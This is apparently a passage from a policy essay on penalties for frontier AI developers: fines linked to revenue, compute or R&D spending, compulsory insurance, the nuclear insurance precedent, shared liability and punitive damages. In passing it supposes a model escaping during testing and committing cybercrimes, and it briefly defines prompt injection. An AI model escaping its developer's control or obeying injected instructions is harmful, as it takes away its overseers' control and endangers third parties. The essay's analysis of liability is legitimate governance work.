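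The version that passed in June 2025 replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to a note by the law firm Willkie (2025). The final law lowered these to $1 million and $3 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training frontier models, the maximum for a first violation therefore fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

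### What a tenth of a training run would deter

If fines are capped at 10% of a run's cost, the maximum fine for a $100 million run is $10 million. The maximum exceeds Europe's €15 million only for runs that cost more than €150 million.

That is plenty for routine duties. With a 30% chance of detection, a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $3 million, more than three times the highest estimate above for the annual cost of federal reporting. New York's first version would have applied the percentage fine to these duties, while California's bill mostly would not have.

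A fine of this size is much too small to stop a developer from rushing. In the earlier example, Reflection AI's owners might gain $250 million by skipping a month of tests. With the same 30% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $833 million to deter them. At California's rate of 10%, the training run would have to cost more than $8.3 billion to produce a fine that large. Even at a 30% rate, it would have to cost $2.8 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates spread the cost of the chips over their working life, so cloud prices would usually give a higher figure, but probably not ten times higher.

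Training costs are a better base than revenue for a laboratory without sales, then, but 10% is probably too low a rate. For the largest developers, the base itself would be a step backwards. A tenth of a $500 million run is $50 million, while 3% of Anthropic's estimated 2026 revenue is about $1.5 billion. A legislator who wanted to reach both kinds of developer could keep the European rule and add to it:

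maximum fine = max(3% of turnover, 10% of training cost, €15 million).

The maximum fine would then be €100 million for a laboratory with no sales and a €1 billion training run, and would still be €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover.

None of these amounts would do much to prevent a catastrophe if the developer owed the fine only afterwards. In the previous section's example, a firm spends nothing on care unless it could lose more than $1 billion. After a large accident, damages under California's bill would already have put most of a small developer's assets at risk. The percentage fine would have mattered more when a developer had endangered the public but nobody yet had a loss to sue over.

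### Research spending as a test of coverage

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate companies at the frontier instead of individual models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because the clause includes planned spending, it could cover a new laboratory before its first large training run.

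Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about compute thresholds is based on models released after California's bill. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but they think it almost certainly fell outside the bill's definition. A test based on OpenAI's total spending would have covered the company whichever model it released. It would also cover dangers that do not depend on any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

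A company could try to escape these fines by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, in banking and labour law for example, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. To guard against such evasion, California's bill directed courts to disregard corporate boundaries if affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged them to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate the recovery of penalties.

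They concede that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. If cheap models become able to help people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will miss most of the relevant firms. They think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

These arguments concern which companies a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose a penalty base or take a position on which duties covered companies should have. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework use spending to determine coverage but base ordinary fines on something else. But a law that already requires a company to calculate its research spending could easily use the same figure to set fines. A developer that spent $1.5 billion a year and sold nothing would face a maximum fine of $45 million at 3% of that spending, or $150 million at 10%.

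### How much of the spending to count

Appenzeller and Perault, who favour revenue thresholds, object that the final training run is only a small part of a model's cost. They estimate that as much as 90% of the cost comes earlier, in data curation, software, experiments and failed runs.

Denain and Wu's figures provide an independent check, comparing spending on final runs with total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

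| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | 10% of final runs | 10% of all R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $48 million | $500 million |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.2 million | $14 million |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $2.7 million | $22 million |

The 90% estimate therefore looks about right for OpenAI and Z.ai, and somewhat high for MiniMax. The margins of error are wide. Denain and Wu count only computing power, while Appenzeller and Perault also include some other costs.

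The estimate strengthens Appenzeller and Perault's case against cost-based coverage thresholds, since a start-up that counted all its costs could easily exceed $100 million. For a penalty, it is more a reason to widen the base beyond final training runs. A fine of 10% of OpenAI's spending on final runs would have been only about 1% of its R&D compute spending that year. A legislator could raise the rate instead, but relative to total R&D compute spending, a fine on final runs would still be more than twice as large for MiniMax as for OpenAI. It would also give developers an incentive to move work out of the final run.

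Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) similarly argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count all of a project's technical costs and compute, including data preparation, discarded versions and any larger model trained to teach a smaller one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues think this narrower count would let developers hide much of their work.

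The standards would allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but developers would have to justify them in itemised reports that auditors could check. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, it could replace human-written data, which is expensive but uses no compute, with machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot. Regulators would update the standards perhaps every three or six months.

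Some costs would remain hard to assign. Basic research may contribute to five models or to none, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it crashes and has to restart. These questions matter a great deal under a law that depends on whether one model used more than 10²⁶ operations, but less for a fine based on a company's total annual spending on R&D compute, which doesn't have to be divided among models.

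### Models built on other models

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable one. It can make the cost of the final training run almost meaningless as a measure of what went into the model. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of DeepSeek training one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on reasoning produced by DeepSeek's own system. They estimate that the final run probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. At 10%, the maximum fine could be less than $100 if only the final run counted, or about $100 million if all the research did.

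Casper and colleagues would count the developer's own spending, including the cost of its own teacher model and of any queries it bought from other companies. They criticise the figure of less than $6 million that DeepSeek reported for the direct development of DeepSeek-V3, because it left out the cost of training the more powerful model that taught it. They would exclude open models and data that a developer gets free from others, because records of what those cost are often missing and anyone else could use them too. But they suggest still counting the developer's own releases from roughly the previous six months, so that it cannot exclude the cost of a half-finished model by publishing it first.

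This is sensible accounting, but it leaves a compute-linked fine very weak against a developer that modifies someone else's model. A company that spent $2 million training the safeguards out of an open-weight model could be fined at most $200,000. New York's first version treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, which helps cover such models but adds only the small cost of distillation to the penalty base. A fixed minimum like Europe's would strengthen the penalty more.

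Counting what a developer pays for queries doesn't solve the problem either. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Whatever MiniMax paid for them would be a small fraction of what Anthropic spent on the model that produced them.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after its initial training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on this later stage and started from a smaller model. A fine linked to compute could therefore have been lower for the newer model.

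Including reinforcement learning in the count is fairly easy, because the developer still pays for the computing power. The amended New York text published by the State Senate counts both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward its 10²⁶-operation threshold. For a penalty, dollars are probably a better measure than operations. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than initial training, so the same number of operations would take more hours of paid computing.

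Computing power used after training is harder to account for. A reasoning model often gives better answers when it has more time to work, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such methods as a way to improve capabilities after training. Dozens of small models working together may also do what a single large one can. Part of a model's capability therefore depends on spending after training, often by customers.

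A law could base fines on a developer's total spending on compute, but this would bring back some of the problems of using revenue, because popular developers spend more on serving users. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and some of that paid for answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year. Fines based on total spending would better match the size of these companies, but two developers with equally dangerous models would face different fines if one had more users.

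A better base for fines might be the computing power a developer uses for its own purposes, including training, experiments and internal use of its models, but not service to customers. Unlike revenue, this would rise when a laboratory kept a powerful model in-house and used it for research. The developer would have to meter internal and customer use separately, and the distinction would get harder to draw if future models kept learning while they served customers.

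### When training gets cheaper

Better methods and data let developers reach a given capability with less training compute each year, so a fine based on compute may shrink while the danger stays the same. Estimates of this rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 study that found a rate of two- to sixfold a year. The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute anyone has needed to reach each level of capability.

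These are estimates of training efficiency. The price of using a model of fixed capability has fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that prices also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. A legislator who used the price figures would greatly overestimate how quickly training costs fall.

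The table starts with a model that costs $1 billion to train and assumes that the price of computing power stays the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | 10% fine after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $11 million |
| 10-fold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 60-fold | $17 million | $280,000 | $28,000 |

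Cheaper chips would lower these costs further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would cut the two-year figures by more than half. California's bill would have let officials lower the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost minimum, which would have risen with inflation. On Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could have matched a $1 billion model a year later without being covered by the bill.

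At the frontier, by contrast, Epoch AI's dashboard shows the compute used for language models growing fivefold a year and training costs rising 3.5-fold. A fine linked to compute would therefore keep growing for the leaders while shrinking for developers that copy what the leaders did two years ago.

Small developers may not benefit from better methods as much as the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, the followers' costs will fall more slowly. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the paper extrapolates to runs 100,000 times larger. The paper also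 doesn't account for better data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind much of the progress.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that efficiency gains could eventually make dangerous training possible on small, unmonitored computing clusters, or even a single consumer graphics card. If that happened, it would hardly matter how a law calculated its fines, because the regulator might not know who had trained the model, and the developer might have few assets.

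### Whether the fine taxes safety work

A levy on compute would make every training run more expensive, including runs that make a model safer. A fine would apply only after a violation, so a developer that follows the rules would pay nothing, however much compute it used.

The fine still slightly discourages scale if careful developers sometimes break rules by mistake. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of an accidental violation that leads to the full 10% fine. Each additional $1 million of compute then adds $5,000 to its expected costs, or 0.5% of the extra spending, compared with $100,000 under a 10% levy.

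Safety work adds to the base in the same way. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national security risks. The developer would have to justify each exemption, because much of what companies call safety work also makes a model more useful. The exemption could matter a lot for a coverage threshold, since a little extra testing might push a developer over it, but it matters much less for a fine that applies only after a violation. In the example above, $10 million of safety testing would add only $50,000 to the expected fine, which may be less than the cost of documenting and auditing the exemption.

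A fine based on a completed training run also doesn't discourage release, whereas a fine on revenue slightly does. By the time a developer decides whether to delay a launch for more tests, it has already spent the money, and the maximum fine is the same whether the model earns nothing or $10 billion. But the maximum is also the same whether the developer gives the model to a hundred researchers or a hundred million customers. A court could impose less than the maximum for the smaller release, but it could not go above 10% for the larger one, even if a hidden fault had put far more people at risk.

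## The case for compulsory insurance and shared liability

A fine cannot take more than a developer has, whether it is based on revenue or compute. Compulsory insurance can put more money at stake, because the insurer also stands to lose. If a law requires a laboratory with $1 billion in assets to carry $20 billion of cover before it trains a frontier model, the insurer has to judge how dangerous the laboratory is and set the premium accordingly. Such a law imposes a financial responsibility requirement, which is a legal duty to show in advance, through insurance, assets or a bond, that one could pay for harm.

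### How a premium changes the calculation

In the earlier example, a firm with $1 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm spent nothing on care, which left a 10% chance of an accident.

Suppose the law now requires the firm to insure for $2 billion. A break-even insurer charges $2 billion times the chance of an accident, which is $200 million if the firm takes no care. If the insurer can check the firm's precautions and lowers the premium to match, the firm minimizes its total cost by spending about $110 million on care. The chance of an accident then falls to 3.3% and the premium to $67 million, so care and insurance together cost $177 million.

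| Cover required | Spending on care | Remaining risk | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10% | None |
| $100 million | $10 million | 9.1% | $9 million |
| $2 billion | $110 million | 3.3% | $67 million |
| $20 billion | $304 million | 0.5% | $95 million |
| $99 billion (with its own assets, all the harm) | $461 million | 0.1% | $99 million |

These figures leave out the insurer's overheads and profit, and the small amount by which the premium reduces the firm's own assets. A different formula for risk would change the figures, but a small policy would still barely change what the firm does.

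The firm owes the premium even if no accident happens, which can stop projects that should not go ahead. With full cover, the firm would pay $560 million for care and insurance, so it would give up the $300 million training run it would otherwise have carried out.

Insurers can also make precautions a condition of cover. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

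Another argument for mandatory insurance applies even to rich developers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points out that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium is based on the risk estimate of an insurer, which loses money if it is too optimistic, rather than on a founder's guess.

### Moral hazard, and why firms go without cover

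A firm that could never pay for an accident has no financial reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. Without cover, the firm in the example has an expected loss of $100 million. A $2 billion policy would cost it $200 million, and it would still have a 10% chance of losing its remaining $800 million, so its expected cost would rise to $280 million. The extra money would protect only its victims. Shavell shows that this holds for any firm whose assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, if it cares only about its expected costs.

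Insurance also gives a firm less reason to avoid losses, because the insurer pays for them. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Shavell distinguishes two forms, both of which arise when the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is.

Insurance can create moral hazard even in firms that could pay for the harm they cause. A technology group that can cover all $100 billion of harm would spend $461 million on precautions. If it had $20 billion of insurance at a price that didn't depend on its precautions, it would have only $80 billion of its own money at stake and would spend $438 million.

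If an accident would bankrupt a firm even with insurance, the cover doesn't change its incentives, because the firm loses everything either way. But paying the premium leaves it with less to lose, so it spends less on care. If insurers cannot observe care, a firm with $5 billion that had to buy $15 billion of cover would pay a premium of about $320 million. Its spending on care would fall from $161 million to $154 million, and the risk would rise from 2% to 2.1%. In this example, compulsory insurance does little damage, but it doesn't make the firm safer.

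Insurers can limit moral hazard by making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, raising prices for careless ones and refusing claims from those that broke the terms. The evidence on pollution insurance that Trout reviews is mixed. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while cover for rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. These rare disasters are closer to the accidents that frontier AI laws address.

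Shavell also considers the opposite policy, a ban on liability insurance. A firm that fears large losses might take more care if it could not insure against them. American law already prevents companies from insuring against criminal fines and certain civil penalties. Where that rule applies to an AI fine, insurance does not weaken the fine, because the insurer pays the victims and the developer pays the regulator.

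### Insurance or a minimum level of assets?

Instead of requiring insurance, a government could let only firms with enough money of their own train frontier models. Shavell compares this rule with compulsory insurance in small numerical examples, restated here in millions of dollars.

In the first example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing an accident with $100 million of harm, whatever precautions a firm takes. Two-thirds of firms would gain $5 million from the activity and the rest would gain $15 million. Expected harm is $10 million, so only the high-gain firms should take part. An asset minimum of $50 million keeps out the low-gain firms, because each would expect to lose at least the $5 million it gains. But it also excludes every high-gain firm with less than $50 million in assets. Requiring $100 million in assets and insurance combined works better, because each firm then faces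 $10 million in premiums and expected losses. Low-gain firms drop out, and any high-gain firm that can afford the premium can stay.

In the second example, a firm can take a precaution that costs $2.49 million and cuts the chance of the accident from 15% to 10%. A firm with $50 million takes the precaution because it reduces the firm's expected losses by $2.5 million. Now suppose the law requires the firm to top up its assets with insurance, and the insurer cannot see whether the firm took the precaution. After paying a premium of $3.66 million, the firm has $46.34 million left to lose. The precaution would now save it only $2.32 million, so the firm skips the precaution. In this example, an asset minimum of $50 million works better than any insurance requirement. A lower insurance requirement would avoid the problem for this firm but would allow poorer firms that take no care to operate.

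Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better if insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, and that either approach may be better if they cannot. Businesses can usually borrow against future profits to pay premiums, so requiring full cover is less likely to exclude useful firms than useful individuals. But both kinds of requirement tend to do harm when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can already refuse to buy a dangerous product or pay less for it. The argument for compulsory cover is therefore strongest for harm to outsiders, such as people whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack.

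Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely, whereas Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that care limits the damage. An AI developer might limit damage by monitoring a model closely enough to shut it down soon after it starts causing harm.

That change makes poor firms behave much worse. Suppose an accident has a fixed 10% chance, and $100 million of monitoring would cut the harm from $20 billion to $2 billion. A firm with $2.5 billion could pay the smaller sum. Monitoring would cost it $300 million in total, including its expected damages, while ignoring the danger would cost $250 million, a 10% chance of losing everything. It therefore spends nothing. In Kim and Koh's model, a firm takes full care only if its assets are at least

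harm with full care + (cost of care ÷ chance of an accident),

which is $3 billion here. A government might do best to exclude every firm below that line. In Shavell's model, it should always admit some firms that fall slightly short of being able to pay.

Shavell's paper and Kim and Koh's differ less than Trout suggests. Trout reads them as giving opposite advice, with asset minimums for firms that control the chance of an accident and insurance for those that control its size. But Kim and Koh agree with Shavell that insurance does at least as well as asset minimums when there is no moral hazard, and they assume there is none. In their model, a policy pays a fixed sum after any accident, and the firm keeps whatever is left after damages. A firm with $500 million would buy about $2.8 billion of cover, so it would gain by keeping the damage down to $2 billion. An ordinary liability policy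 pays only what the firm owes, which removes most of that incentive unless the insurer can check the firm's monitoring. In both models, then, the choice between asset minimums and insurance depends on what insurers can observe inside a laboratory.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring rare disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American power reactors to arrange cover for harm to the public, and limits the total they can owe. An operator's insurance also covers suppliers and others who may be legally responsible, so claims are paid from one source. In effect, only the operator is liable, although suppliers are not formally immune. After a serious enough accident, operators give up most of their defences, so liability is in effect strict and victims don't have to prove negligence.

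Nuclear insurance has two layers. Owners pay an annual premium for $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The amount was $450 million until January 2024.

If a nuclear accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum for these "retrospective premiums" at about $158 million per reactor, which would raise about $15 billion across 95 reactors. A permitted 5% surcharge and the first $500 million bring the total to just over $16 billion. Owners would pay in annual instalments, and the maximum rises with inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society.

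A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe almost $3.2 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. It would owe the same amount however safe its own reactors were, so this layer gives it little direct reason to improve them, though it does give the company a reason to worry about the safety of other companies' reactors.

The industry has acted on that worry. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of insurance, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety practices. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive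 and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites the case as evidence that an industry can police itself when each firm pays for the others' failures.

Nuclear power is a favourable case for insurance, however, because reactors cannot move, they change slowly, and the government already licenses and inspects them. It's difficult to say how much of their safety record comes from insurance. The $16 billion limit would also leave a very large accident mostly uncovered. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts a limit for AI too, because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, but proposes setting it well above what developers could pay themselves. It suggests that raising the limit much beyond $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies develop without making them more careful.

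### A shallow mandate and a deep one

In the later of the two papers, Trout compares two ways to write an insurance mandate for AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could benefit from a mandate. According to the paper, the company did not fund the research.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
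| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for threats such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
| Eligible insurers | Any, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only highly rated insurers outside the developer's control |

Trout expects insurers to readily offer the shallow version, but with little effect. They would compete for customers in a new market, charge too little and learn about the risk only as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive moves money within a corporate group and has little reason to make its parent more careful.

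The deep version has the opposite problem, because insurers might refuse to sell the cover. After talking to people in the industry, Trout thinks a few specialist insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, whereas cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. A law that simply required $2 billion of cover might therefore halt frontier development, which Trout does not want.

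Under this solution, the government would first encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If the developers failed to agree, it would force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association to share the risk. Trout expects the mutual to charge less because it would return surpluses to its members. Trout also expects it to do more to prevent losses because developers could lend it engineers.

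Trout prefers this version partly because the insurer would have no competitors. An insurer that pays for safety research normally helps its rivals too, since they can offer its customers cheaper policies once those customers become safer. A single insurer would keep the benefit. It would also have only a few customers to inspect and billions of dollars at stake with each. And unlike a developer, it wouldn't lose market share if it made everyone test for longer.

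The main weakness is that a mutual's owners are the companies it is supposed to discipline. They might prefer low premiums and lenient inspections to high standards, especially if they are all in a hurry. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by the usual practice in its industry, so a single insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping that practice lax. Trout therefore wants strict liability alongside the mandate, so that the insurer saves money only if there are fewer accidents.

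The required sum also looks low for insurance meant to cover catastrophes. In the example above, $2 billion of cover cuts the risk by two-thirds but still leaves more than $3 billion in expected harm. In an accident that cost $100 billion, the policy would pay 2% of the damage.

### What insurers have done with new risks

Critics of these plans doubt that insurers make good regulators. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue this in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which Trout discusses at length. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other and encouraged precautions that are documented but mostly not carried out. They have often been reluctant to pay for prevention that competitors could copy, and Trout's deep mandate is largely an answer to this last objection. These critics do accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

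Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a similar lesson from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Cyber insurers have found it hard to judge how secure each customer is, and AI insurers may find it harder still to judge a model's risk. Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity, and that insurers can require specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each reduces risk.

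Another of their objections, which is harder to answer, is that a liability insurer saves money both when its customer avoids an accident and when the customer avoids blame for one. Cyber insurers have sometimes relied on legal manoeuvres when better security would have cost more. An insurer of frontier AI could similarly advise a developer not to write down what its tests found. Strict liability would help, because a developer would owe damages for an accident however good its records looked, but lawyers could still dispute whether its model caused the harm.

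Insurers are also withdrawing cover. Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by accident. As losses grew in 2025, more insurers wrote AI exclusions into their policies. Trout cites a November report that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI. These exclusions hardly change the cover for catastrophes, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and their limits are far too low for a disaster.

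Insurers are removing AI from $5 million policies, and both advocates and critics of compulsory insurance can use this as evidence. It suggests that voluntary insurance will not solve the problem, which supports a mandate. But these insurers seem unlikely to volunteer for $2 billion policies. Governments have faced such reluctance before. Insurers would not cover nuclear plants in the industry's early days, and affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared after the attacks of September 2001. In both cases, the government had to intervene before insurers would offer cover.

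### Making other developers pay

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, resembles the second layer of nuclear insurance without the first. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other developers would together pay the rest. In the usual example, a developer with $5 billion causes $100 billion of harm, and its competitors owe the remaining $95 billion.

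Price-Anderson charges the same amount for every large reactor, but Friedman would charge riskier developers more. The formula could combine compute, the number of parameters in a developer's models and revenue from AI products. Friedman's precedent is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits and charges each bank based on measures of its finances and risk. This alternative to revenue-based fines could therefore still use revenue to estimate danger, but only alongside other measures.

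The most obvious objection to shared liability is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if others would pay. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up everything it has. A government might instead want to rescue a developer that was close to an important safety discovery, or whose staff and models might otherwise go to a less careful owner. In that case, the law could treat the others' payments as a loan that the developer must repay.

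The exhaustion threshold works, but because of it the scheme does not directly make a developer with limited assets more careful. A firm with $5 billion would still spend only $161 million on care. Any improvement has to come from pressure by its rivals, which might agree on common tests, share safety tools or set up a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. Friedman would add an exemption from competition law to make such agreements easier.

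How well shared liability works depends on whether developers can observe and influence their rivals' safety practices. Unlike nuclear operators, who open their plants to the same inspectors, AI developers guard their methods from each other. A developer that suspected a competitor of skipping tests would have few ways to stop it. The statute could give developers a right to send independent auditors into each other's laboratories, which would make the pressure they put on each other much more credible.

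Developers could also owe enormous sums. A nuclear operator owes at most about $158 million per reactor, plus the surcharge. Without a similar cap, a developer with a 20% share would owe $19 billion in this example and much more after an accident on the scale of a pandemic, so one developer's accident could bankrupt several others.

### Liability for disasters and near misses

All these schemes depend on developers being liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit group concerned with risks from advanced technology, would establish that liability in any state that adopted it. It covers developers, whatever their revenue, that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries,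 significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Losses over a year can count toward the numerical thresholds.

A developer would be strictly liable for such harm, so careful testing would be no defence. It also could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to customers. The state could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no maximum if the violation involved critical infrastructure.

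The model bill does not require insurance or a minimum level of assets, which is a serious gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which sets out the reasons for the bill, warns that one failure could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. Few developers could absorb it either. Strict liability also gives a judgment-proof developer less reason to take care than a negligence rule does, so it works better with compulsory insurance than on its own.

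Ramakrishnan (2026) considers after-the-fact liability inadequate by itself and in some ways perverse, partly because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer may be reluctant to look for dangers if its findings could later be used as evidence against it. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate properly.

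Illinois's SB 3444 would instead limit developers' liability for severe harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that met those conditions would have much less liability to insure, so even a mandate requiring high coverage would cost it little and have little effect on its behavior.

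Some disasters, such as an accident that destroyed the economy, would be so large that no insurer or court could compensate the victims afterwards. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts should make the developer pay punitive damages on top of compensation, based on how much worse the accident could have been.

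For example, a model might have a 0.01% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of a smaller accident that exposes the same fault. Punitive damages of $20 billion after the smaller accident would make the developer's expected payment $1 billion, the same as the expected loss. Fixing the fault would avoid both the payment and the harm.

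This is a clever way to make developers pay for a danger before it happens, but it has practical problems. Jurors would have to estimate the probability of something unprecedented, and mistaking 0.01% for 0.1% would raise the award from $20 billion to $200 billion. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would prevent a $20 billion award for a $100 million accident. A developer with $5 billion could not pay such an award anyway, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers would be paid before its victims received the punitive part.

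Weil therefore also supports insurance, but would have it pay only once the developer has spent all its own assets, to limit moral hazard. *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) analyses a policy of this kind for companies in general. It finds that companies would sell shares to build a reserve large enough for the biggest liability they expect, and would then no longer be judgment-proof. That seems plausible for a liability of $1 billion, but few investors would let a start-up keep $100 billion in reserve.

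### A laboratory without sales, and a model without an owner

Unlike a fine set as a percentage of revenue, an insurance premium would be a substantial expense for a laboratory with no revenue. At 6 to 10% of the maximum payout, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. For Safe Superintelligence (SSI), that is 1.5 to 2.5% of the roughly $8 billion it has raised, and it would owe the premium every year, with or without a product. The EU's fixed fine is about $17 million and applies only after a violation. For Anthropic, the same premium would be at most 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter sales.

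An insurance mandate that took effect when a developer released a model might never apply to SSI. Yet a model can escape and commit cybercrimes during testing, which is one of Trout's examples of an accident that insurance should cover. A mandate with a compute threshold that applied before training began would avoid this gap.

Premiums could also end up depending on revenue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers that cannot assess a developer's technology to base prices on visible facts, such as the size of its operations and the industries its products serve. A secretive laboratory with a small staff and no customers would then look cheap to insure. The insurer would need access to the laboratory's models and training plans to judge the risk accurately, so the mandate should make that access a condition of cover.

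Friedman's formula has a milder version of the same weakness. Suppose it gave equal weight to compute and AI revenue, and a laboratory had 2% of the industry's compute and no sales. The laboratory would owe 1% of the shared bill, or $950 million out of $95 billion, compared with $1.9 billion if the formula counted only compute.

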